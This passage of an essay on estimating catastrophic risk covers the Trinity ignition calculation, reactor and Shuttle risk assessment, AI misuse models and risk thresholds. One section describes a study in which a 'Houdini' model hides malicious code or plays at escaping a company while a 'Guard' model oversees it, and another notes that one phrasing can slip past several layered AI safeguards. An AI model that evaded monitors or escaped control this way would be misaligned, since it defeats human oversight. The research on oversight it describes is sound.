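Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which is a reason to doubt the interview itself. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's. That might explain why Compton kept worrying, but it makes it harder to believe that he compared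 a calculated probability with a limit.

It is well established that Oppenheimer and Compton took the danger seriously, that several physicists worked on it, and that they were satisfied before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The limit, however, depends on one magazine article published fourteen years after the test. LA-602 gives no probability of ignition. Its factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, and converting it into a probability would require estimating how likely the assumptions were to be wrong by more than that factor.

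Bethe's "impossible" also needs qualifying, because a calculation can rule out ignition of the air only if its physics, list of reactions and arithmetic are all correct.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this qualification into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*. The public wants to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether the argument is sound or not:

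P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand as well. The first half of the formula is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, which is still about one in a billion. The second half is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, which is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

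The formula also shows which kinds of extra work would help:

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |

If a team has outsiders check its argument, and this makes a hidden flaw ten times less likely, the total risk falls by about nine-tenths. Refining the calculation until the answer is a thousand times smaller barely reduces the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

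Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one and ten in every thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Biomedicine is only a loose guide to physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the calculation, the model and the theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was flawed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

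Ord and colleagues take their example of a failed model from Los Alamos. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They knew the theory well, but their model assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute. The fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more fuel for fusion and, by Ord and colleagues' account, most of the bomb's energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

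Castle Bravo is an imperfect parallel to the ignition calculation, because its designers wanted the most accurate prediction of the yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overstated the danger. Still, experts in a hard science who knew the stakes were high made a serious error at Castle Bravo.

Uncertainty can lower the estimate of an ordinary risk as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has so little room to fall that almost any correction will raise it. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is flawed and that we should take the report's one in a billion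 at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is sound brings the estimate to about one in ten million.

Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. In the atmospheric case, there are reasons to think this chance was small. A 20% error in the rate at which X-rays escape would have made LA-602 wrong without making the air flammable. For the atmosphere to ignite, an error would have had to be very large, in the dangerous direction, and relevant at temperatures a bomb could reach.

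### Letting nature run the experiment

One way to rely less on theory is to find a place where the dangerous event has already had many chances to happen. In 1946, Bethe used stars, which contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If those elements reacted easily at stellar temperatures, he argued, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He called this only "supplementary evidence", because knowledge of the temperatures inside stars was itself partly theoretical.

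Particle physicists later developed the idea much further. Some people feared that colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others worried about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reply, called the *cosmic-ray argument*, is that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by particles from space, many with more energy than any collider can produce.

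This argument had a gap. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, anything dangerous it made would fly off at high speed and might pass harmlessly through the Moon, but two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave the same object almost at rest inside the Earth. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York dealt with this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space, where any dangerous products would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them. It used the number of stars that astronomers see exploding to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the reasoning. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

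The argument also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running on the basis of that argument for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. If planets were often destroyed, the few remaining observers would all live on planets that had survived by luck, and would think them safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

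The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, used several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, similar black holes made by cosmic rays should carry an electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they carried no charge, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. One mistake is unlikely to defeat all of these arguments, so they offer more protection than a single very small probability estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the estimate is far more likely to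 be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider should not be the final word. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the report's argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for so low a figure. They recommended that independent groups repeat the work, and that a team looking for danger be set against one trying to assess it neutrally.

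### A Compton constant for AI

In a 2025 paper, Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a similar calculation for AI. They define the *Compton constant* as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and name it after the Buck story, which they call apocryphal. Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He also hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

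The paper uses four games in which one language model, the Guard, tries to catch or resist another, the Houdini. In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to measure how each side's skill grew with general ability. They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still.

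With a gap of 400 points between the first Guard and the final Houdini, oversight succeeded in an estimated 9.4% of escape games and 10% of code inspections. In chess, a player 400 points weaker than the opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. The best result was 51.7%, in a game where the Guard judges a debate, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

These numbers are not a Compton constant for any real system. Engels and colleagues say that playing at escape is very different from escaping, that they told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and that failures in a real chain might not be independent. They expect more realistic versions of the games to give a usable estimate. They also show why the constant alone would not be enough. If a new round of oversight began each month and each round carried a 1% risk of permanent loss of control,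 the chance of having lost control would pass one half in less than six years.

The main objection is that AI has no theory comparable to the physics. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew that the answer depended on the balance between energy gained and energy lost, and they could compare the two. Nobody has found an equivalent comparison for loss of control. Without one, expert estimates vary widely. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated the danger from highly advanced AI at 90%. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10–20% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible one by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

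*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Decision-makers often have only rough, disputed judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. These are good reasons to make estimates and act on them, and claimed risks as high as 10% don't need to be calculated to six decimal places. But these arguments don't make the estimates as reliable as the ignition calculation.

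Suppose an AI company calculates a one-in-a-million risk of losing control, but there is an even chance that its method is flawed and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. By Ord's formula, the total risk is then about 5%. Almost all of that comes from the last two probabilities, which somebody had to judge, rather than from the company's calculation.

Better experiments could narrow that gap, but a test of an AI model usually underestimates what the model can do. LA-602, by contrast, assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than it could plausibly be, so the true danger had to be lower than the calculated one, provided the list of reactions was complete. A developer who wanted to copy the physicists' method would need an upper limit on what the model could do, and a failed escape in a game does not provide one.

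## Estimating how likely an accident is

The physicists at Los Alamos wanted to show that a disaster was impossible. Reactor engineers cannot do that, because a core that loses its cooling will melt. They need to know how often this will happen, but there may be no past meltdowns to count. *Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the frequency of such an accident from smaller events that are common enough to count, such as power cuts and pump failures.

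### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose a reactor loses outside electricity once every ten years on average. A diesel generator should then start and run the cooling pumps. If it doesn't, a separate pump driven by the reactor's steam should keep the core cool. Suppose also that the generator fails one time in a hundred and the steam pump one time in fifty.

An *event tree* starts from the initiating event, here the power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The frequency of each path through the tree is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on that path.

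| After the power cut | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The generator starts | The core stays cool | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| The generator fails and the steam pump works | The core stays cool, with no safeguard left | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.00098 |
| The generator and the steam pump both fail | The core melts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 |

The last figure, 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, means an average of one meltdown every 50,000 years at this reactor. A country with a hundred such reactors would have, on average, one meltdown about every 500 years and the near miss in the middle row about once a decade, so its regulator could check part of the calculation without waiting for a meltdown.

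The generator's failure rate of 0.01 may come from a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the starter motor breaks in 0.005 of attempts, fuel fails to arrive in 0.004, and the battery is flat in 0.001. Any one of these can stop the generator, so an *OR gate* joins them. For two independent causes A and B, the probability at an OR gate is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The last term is tiny when both causes are rare, so engineers can add the three figures to get about 0.01. An *AND gate* joins causes that must all occur. If the plant had two generators and needed only one, both would have to fail, and the probability would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

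### Common-cause failure

Multiplying like this is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several safeguards together. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

Now suppose that the battery that starts the generator also opens the valves of the steam pump. A flat battery causes a tenth of the generator's failures, and each time it disables the pump as well. In the other nine-tenths, the pump still fails one time in fifty:

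0.1 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.009 × 0.02) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year

This is about one meltdown every 8,500 years, nearly six times the earlier estimate, although the generator and the pump are each almost as reliable as before. The shared battery now accounts for about 85% of the risk. If engineers made the rest of the pump ten times more reliable, the risk would fall only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. A separate battery for the pump would bring the risk back to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

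AI developers rely on layers of safeguards. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred and a monitor behind it misses one in fifty, a company that multiplied the two rates would expect one dangerous request in 5,000 to get past both. But if both safeguards run on the same language model, a phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other. If this happens with a tenth of the requests the filter misses, and the monitor misses one in fifty of the rest, about one dangerous request in 850 gets past both. Attackers look for weaknesses that safeguards share, so the proportion could rise far above a tenth once somebody publishes a phrasing that works.

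### The US reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers had trouble with these calculations for two decades. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the military reactors at Hanford in Washington State, proposed estimating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers. According to Bartel, the engineers and statisticians did not know each other's fields. In the mid-1960s a contractor calculated that a catastrophic accident would happen between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ times a year. The lower rate is one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, did not believe the estimate and attributed the large error to common-cause accidents.

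In 1972 the commission tried again and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. His team of more than fifty people applied event trees and fault trees to two reactors, and in October 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their results as the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. According to the press release, a person living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of a fatal injury in a reactor accident.

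Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated its margins of error. They found that much of the data was inadequate and some of the statistical methods were wrong. Rasmussen's team had not managed to quantify common-cause failures, which would make reactors look safer than they were, but it also gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make them look more dangerous.

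Lewis said on the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, part of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Rasmussen had "greatly understated the uncertainty", but that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had misjudged the risk itself. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that Rasmussen's numbers were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

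Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. The commission agreed with both parts of the review. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

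Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to Bartel's account, a pump in the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. This was a common-cause failure like his example of the two pumps. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but the instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators shut down the pumps that were still moving water through the core. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

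WASH-1400 identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk, whereas designers had worried most about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its total was unreliable. An error that affects all the sequences equally does not change their order. WASH-1400 also drew attention to the sequence in the example above, the loss of outside power followed by the loss of backup power, but the regulator did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

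One accident was not enough to show whether the total was right. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later directed the regulator's research, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He knows the subject very well, but he also spent years helping to develop the method.

### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

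NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. A 1985 NASA document explained that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment", while uncrewed ones used numerical probabilities. After the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

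Existing data could have narrowed this range. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets and needed both to work, so combining them with an OR gate gives a failure rate of about one in 50 per flight if the rate for each rocket is one in 100.

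Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about sixteen times. Only three of the failures came in the second half of that time, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 engine-missions, and the risk is one in 500 for each. NASA's managers claimed the risk was one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre one in 300.

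The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one flight in 68. If the risk had been one in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. With hindsight, NASA's analysts put the risk at roughly one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. If they are right, the engineers of the early 1980s were also too optimistic.

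The successful flights before the accident were little help in choosing between these estimates. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk per flight was one in 100, NASA had a 79% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, and even if it was one in ten, the chance was 8%. A short record without accidents is compatible with almost any risk that is not very large.

### Quantitative models of AI misuse

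Most AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's abilities without estimating how much harm would follow or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm for nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, led the work. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.

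Each of the nine models multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of these succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI brings in 20 more gangs, lets each gang make 25 attempts, and raises the success rate to 7% and the damage to $220,000. No factor has risen by more than 40%, but the expected damage has more than doubled, to about $46 million a year.

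Murray and colleagues first chose combinations of attacker, target and method, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to theft of secrets by governments. For each combination, they estimated the risk without AI from the records of police forces, government agencies and security companies, and had an expert review the figures. They divided every attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. The attacker must succeed at every step (an AND gate), although some steps can be done in several ways. They asked for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, so they did not have to assume that the steps were independent.

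To add the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task. This is the least certain part of the method, because little data connects benchmark scores to the number of companies that criminals rob.

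Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts to estimate these effects for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine accepted. The researchers used a version of the *Delphi method*. Each expert first worked alone and gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each factor. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates alone. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, which can take weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts.

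A *Monte Carlo simulation* then combined the estimates. The computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result was a range of possible annual losses, which made the uncertainty harder to overlook than it was in the WASH-1400 summary. Such a range can still be too narrow if the experts are overconfident.

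In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for fraudulent emails. It reduced the expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that reduction probably arose because the language model that made the estimates often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average. In the one scenario that people and the language model both estimated, the people expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. But people also made mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI.

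Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often conceal successful attacks. The calculations also assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities, with no working safeguards, so the results are estimates of risk before mitigation. To estimate the residual risk, a developer would need to include another factor for how often its safeguards fail.

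### Measuring one factor with a trial

For some factors, researchers can replace expert opinion with an experiment. An *uplift trial* gives AI to one randomly chosen group and withholds it from another, then compares how well the two groups do a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

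Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, without instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed an effect of AI. The result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with AI reached the step. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose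 this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance.

In a risk model, this ratio would apply to the probability that a novice's attempt succeeds. If everything else stayed the same, the expected harm from novices would rise by 42%, though the range runs from a 26% fall to a 162% rise. The trial did not measure the other factors, such as the number of people who try, which AI might increase whether or not it helps them. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

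The trial is also relevant to the method of Murray and colleagues, who use benchmark scores to make inferences about real attacks. Language models were already outperforming experts on some written biology tests when Hong and colleagues began, yet novices who used them still struggled in the laboratory. When the task involved designing pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences. But computer crime requires no manual work, so benchmarks may predict it better than they predict laboratory work.

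Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results also apply only to novices, so they provide little evidence about the well-funded teams in Anthropic's other threat model for biological weapons, who would already have the practical skills and would want help with original research.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported a higher estimate in July 2025. The 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters in its study estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely. The forecast and the trial can both be right, because the forecast covers everyone who might cause an epidemic and allows for changes in how many people try. Even after an experiment has measured one part of the risk, much of the total estimate still depends on judgement.

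### Numbers without failure data

Some of the experts consulted for a 1957 report on reactor accidents refused to give a probability, because a number would imply that one could be calculated. The way WASH-1400's estimate was presented to Congress in 1974 suggests that their concern was reasonable. Dixy Lee Ray, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds are exact, so the comparison made a very uncertain estimate sound exact too. An AI company could give the same false impression with a table of factors that its staff had mostly guessed.

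But NASA's experience shows that an organisation that refuses to calculate a risk still ends up estimating it. The Shuttle's managers preferred judgement to numbers, yet they still put the risk at one in 100,000, with no calculation that an engineer could have checked. An AI company that releases a model has likewise judged that the chance of a catastrophe is small enough, even if nobody has written down a figure. Murray and colleagues want to publish detailed estimates so that experts can find where they disagree. Someone who thinks the total is too low could then dispute the number of attackers, for example, and look for evidence about it.

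Lewis and colleagues recommended that when data are too scarce, analysts should still draw the trees, which show how an accident could unfold. Analysts should give upper and lower limits where they can, but should not be pressed to quantify what nobody can. Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, doubted that such a calculation could ever give high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. A thousand reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only a risk above about one in 330 a year, at 95% confidence. Any claim of a lower risk depends on the model. AI developers have only a few months' experience with their newest systems, so outsiders should be most sceptical when a developer calculates a very small risk. A calculation that ranks safeguards or threats is easier to trust.

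Where failure data are missing, most of the inputs come from experts, and most experts have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

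His list is only a selection and mostly covers what AI can do and how much money it earns. Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects, correctly expecting no large change in employment or economic output by now. They were also sometimes right about abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the SaferAI models, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

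This kind of error does not necessarily undermine the SaferAI estimates, because the experts estimated what would follow if a model could solve a task, not when a model would be able to. A developer that uses the estimates to plan ahead still has to forecast that date. Given the evidence of the last two years, it should prepare its safeguards for an earlier date than the median expert expects.

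## How much risk is accepted, and what happens when a limit is reached

Deciding whether to go ahead requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and British workplaces have set that limit in numbers. AI developers instead set limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest limit for the first time.

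### Limits set in numbers

The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency grade the possible failures of an airliner by severity. A *catastrophic* failure would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that each such failure will happen, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a *hazardous* failure, which might kill a few passengers, and 10⁻⁵ for a *major* one, which makes the crew's work much harder.

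The regulators derived the limit of one failure per billion flight hours from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways, so they divided 10⁻⁷ by a hundred to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

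Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate with fault trees and similar methods, and the regulator has to accept the analysis before it certifies the design. Because a calculation can be wrong, the rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The severity grade can be wrong too. Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it. Unintended activations contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

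*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the limit on a worker's risk of death from their job at about one in 1,000 a year. The limit for a member of the public is one in 10,000 a year. The HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. It also proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed one in 5,000 a year.

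A British employer that stays within these limits must still reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose each of a factory's 100 workers has a one-in-10,000 risk of death a year, and a new guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 100 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, close to the figure British government departments use, the benefit is £200,000. The factory would have to buy the guard if it cost £150,000, and probably if it cost £300,000, but not if it cost £5 million. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

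The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that its neighbours already face, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Since these effects are hard to calculate, the commission's staff also use a simpler goal, that a reactor's core should be seriously damaged less than once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ a year. The imaginary reactor whose generator and steam pump shared a battery would exceed this figure, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. With a second battery, it would be well below it, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Operators don't have to meet the goals to hold a licence, but they do have to comply with detailed engineering rules. The commission uses risk assessments to judge whether those rules are strict enough and whether changes to a plant are acceptable.

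In all three cases a public authority chose the number. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds the same pattern in food and medicines, where government agencies weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers and developers must then show that their products are safe enough. She contrasts this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. Even California's SB 53 leaves the choice of threshold to the developer.

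### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold is a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. Developers use such rules because they can test whether a model finds software flaws or answers questions about viruses, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. A threshold also gives engineers a deadline. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a retrospective by someone who helped METR devise these policies in 2023, one of the original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

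The rule leaves out the probability of harm. Suppose 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. Model A doubles that chance but falls just short of a company's threshold, so the company releases it without special safeguards. It adds 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years. Model B is far above the threshold and would raise the chance to one in 1,000, but its safeguards stop 99 out of 100 people who try to misuse it. It adds 200 × 0.00099 × 0.01, which is also about 0.002 attacks a year. The two models as released add about the same risk, but the rule requires safeguards only for Model B.

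Suppose that Model B's safeguards stop only 90 out of 100 people, so the model adds one attack every 50 years. The company has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable without help from the threshold. If each attack killed 50 people and the HSE's limit for large accidents applied to attacks, even the original version of Model B would exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to stating a limit of this kind. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The HSE attached a frequency to its figure of 50 deaths, but OpenAI gives no frequency for severe harm. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and staff must assess the remaining risk, but it states no maximum for that risk. *OpenAI rewrote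 its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the document, objects that the parts on safeguards generally do not specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants developers to put a number on the risk they accept. Its paper *Responsible Scaling* gives the example of a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI. It contrasts this with an early Anthropic threshold for autonomous models, which a model would reach by passing at least half of a set of tasks at least one time in ten. That score is hard to translate into a risk to society.

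A company that adopted such a number could not show with any precision that it had met it, for the same reasons that the Reactor Safety Study's total was unreliable. It would still have to publish the estimates behind its claim, and other people could dispute them. The company could also use the number to work out how good its safeguards had to be. In the example above, safeguards that stop 90% of misuse would not meet a limit of one attack in 500 years.

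### The same risk in three frameworks

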